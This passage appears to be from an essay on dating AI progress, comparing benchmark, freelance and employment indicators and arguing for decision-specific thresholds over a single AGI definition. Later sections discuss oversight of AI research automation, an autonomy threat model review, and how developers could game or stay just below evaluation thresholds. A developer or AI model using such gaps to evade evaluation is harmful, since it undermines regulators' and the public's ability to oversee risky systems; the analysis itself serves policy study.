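| Use | 17.3% of US firms (November 2025) | 24.6% (October 2026) | About a quarter of firms used AI within two weeks, but this doesn't show how much work they handed over |
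| Young workers' jobs | 15% shortfall in exposed jobs (July 2025) | 19% (June 2026) | Entry-level employment has weakened at the firms in the data, and AI is a plausible cause |
| Whole economy | Unemployment above 4.03% | 4.03% (November 2026) | AI has not caused mass unemployment |

The unemployment figure can't rule out smaller effects, such as lower pay or fewer openings for beginners.

In the breadth row, the index is Epoch AI's and the AGI score comes from Hendrycks and colleagues.

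Agents' Last Exam, another test of connected work, also shows a large rise, but the test has changed. In June, the best pass rate was 24.0 percent, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* now lists a best pass rate of 45.9 percent on a revised set of 122 public tasks, so part of the rise may come from the choice of tasks. Astra fully passes 42.6 percent of these tasks but scores 73.1 percent with partial credit, so anyone who recorded only "Astra's score" could later mistake a change in scoring for progress.

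### What to do when the rows disagree

When the readings disagree, the first step is to check whether they cover the same period, test conditions and kind of work. Only then is it useful to ask whether one of them is wrong. Averaging the rows is the worst response, since no sensible unit combines a time horizon with an unemployment rate.

Epoch AI's tests on its own work seem to conflict with the Remote Labor Index. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the same standards as human work. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. An Epoch AI researcher's earlier attempt to automate his own job had failed on every task. But in a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026),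 none of the six models tested met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

Both results can be right, because the Remote Labor Index measures the share of separate projects a client would accept, whereas Epoch AI asks whether a model works as well as an employee should. A model can improve greatly on both measures and still fall short of the employee standard.

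The freelance market also differs from the Remote Labor Index because clients change what they ask for, while the index keeps its projects fixed. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. This can happen even if AI can already do two in five freelance projects, because a client who makes a logo with ChatGPT never posts the job, and another may hire someone to build something that used to be too expensive. The study therefore can't show how much work AI has taken over.

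Speeding up one part of a job may also leave total output unchanged if the next part is still slow. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study that found coding agents produce more code but not more finished software, because people still have to review the code. Averages across companies can also hide differences between them. Orrell summarizes an analysis by Apollo's chief economist, who found that revenue per worker had risen at the seven largest technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 in the S&P 500.

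Huxiu argues that the dispute over AGI would have ended if AI had crossed the threshold, and notes that three OpenAI executives gave three different answers about how close the company was. But much of that dispute is about definitions, so it is weak evidence about the technology, though good evidence that the term is unclear.

Predictions can help show why two indicators disagree. If test scores have risen but employment hasn't yet changed because hiring takes time to respond, job postings should keep falling in occupations exposed to AI. If the tests overstate what AI can do, firms may buy more of it, but their staff will keep correcting most of its work. Writing down both predictions now makes it harder to explain away the result.

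The procedure can then date a shift to a range of time instead of a single day. For the claim about freelance projects, the conditions might be a score of 50 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a similar result from an independent test, and evidence that clients accept most of the AI's work unchanged. The range begins when the first condition is met and ends when the last one is. Requiring each condition to hold at two reviews in a row would keep one lucky score from setting a date.

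### Who still needs a line

A range of dates is enough for a historian, but some people have to make yes-or-no decisions. A few promises also depend on AGI. For example, OpenAI's 2018 charter said the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and start assisting it. Nobody can hold OpenAI to that promise without knowing what counts as close.

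Most decisions depend on something narrower. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, describes six meanings of AGI, from a human-level generalist to the start of an era, and argues that schools can't wait for people to agree on one. A system can make a school's assumptions obsolete without satisfying every definition. Laws, company policies and institutions could instead use a separate threshold for each decision:

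| Decision | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Whether to release a model with strong hacking skills | Whether it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses without guidance |
| Whether to let AI do AI research with less supervision | How much it speeds up the research and how many of its errors reviewers miss |
| Whether to let AI pay invoices that nobody has read | The error rate in a random sample |
| Whether to expand support for displaced workers | Hiring and employment in exposed occupations |
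| Whether a school should replace take-home essays | Whether a cheap public model can write a passing essay |

Companies already set some restrictions by use. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 for general use but sends many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. Security and life-science teams can apply for adjusted safeguards. Deciding whether Fable 5.2 is AGI wouldn't show which uses need restrictions.

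Critics can fairly object that many thresholds are easier to dispute or evade than one. Each has its own definition, and a developer can choose favorable test conditions or stay just below the limit. METR (2026) judged it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2 but has different restrictions, could *fully* automate AI research and development. A model could double the pace of research while people still did part of the work. METR also relied partly on information from Anthropic, which had the chance to review and edit the summary. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's safety report, has a section titled "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

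Even a threshold based on a measurable input can become outdated. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model at that threshold two years later with a ninth of the computing, well below the limit.

More thresholds also mean more false alarms. If ten tests each have a 5 percent chance of flagging a harmless model, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag it about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A company that has to respond to frequent false alarms will have an incentive to loosen the tests.

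These are good reasons to have a few well-chosen thresholds, but they don't favor a single AGI threshold. Microsoft and OpenAI found AGI hard to define too, and more money depended on each dispute about it. Regulators can make narrow thresholds harder to evade by having outsiders run the tests, fixing the conditions and consequences in advance, and treating an unclear result as a reason to delay when the possible harm is severe. They also need to set a date for replacing each test, since a threshold stops being useful once every new model passes it.
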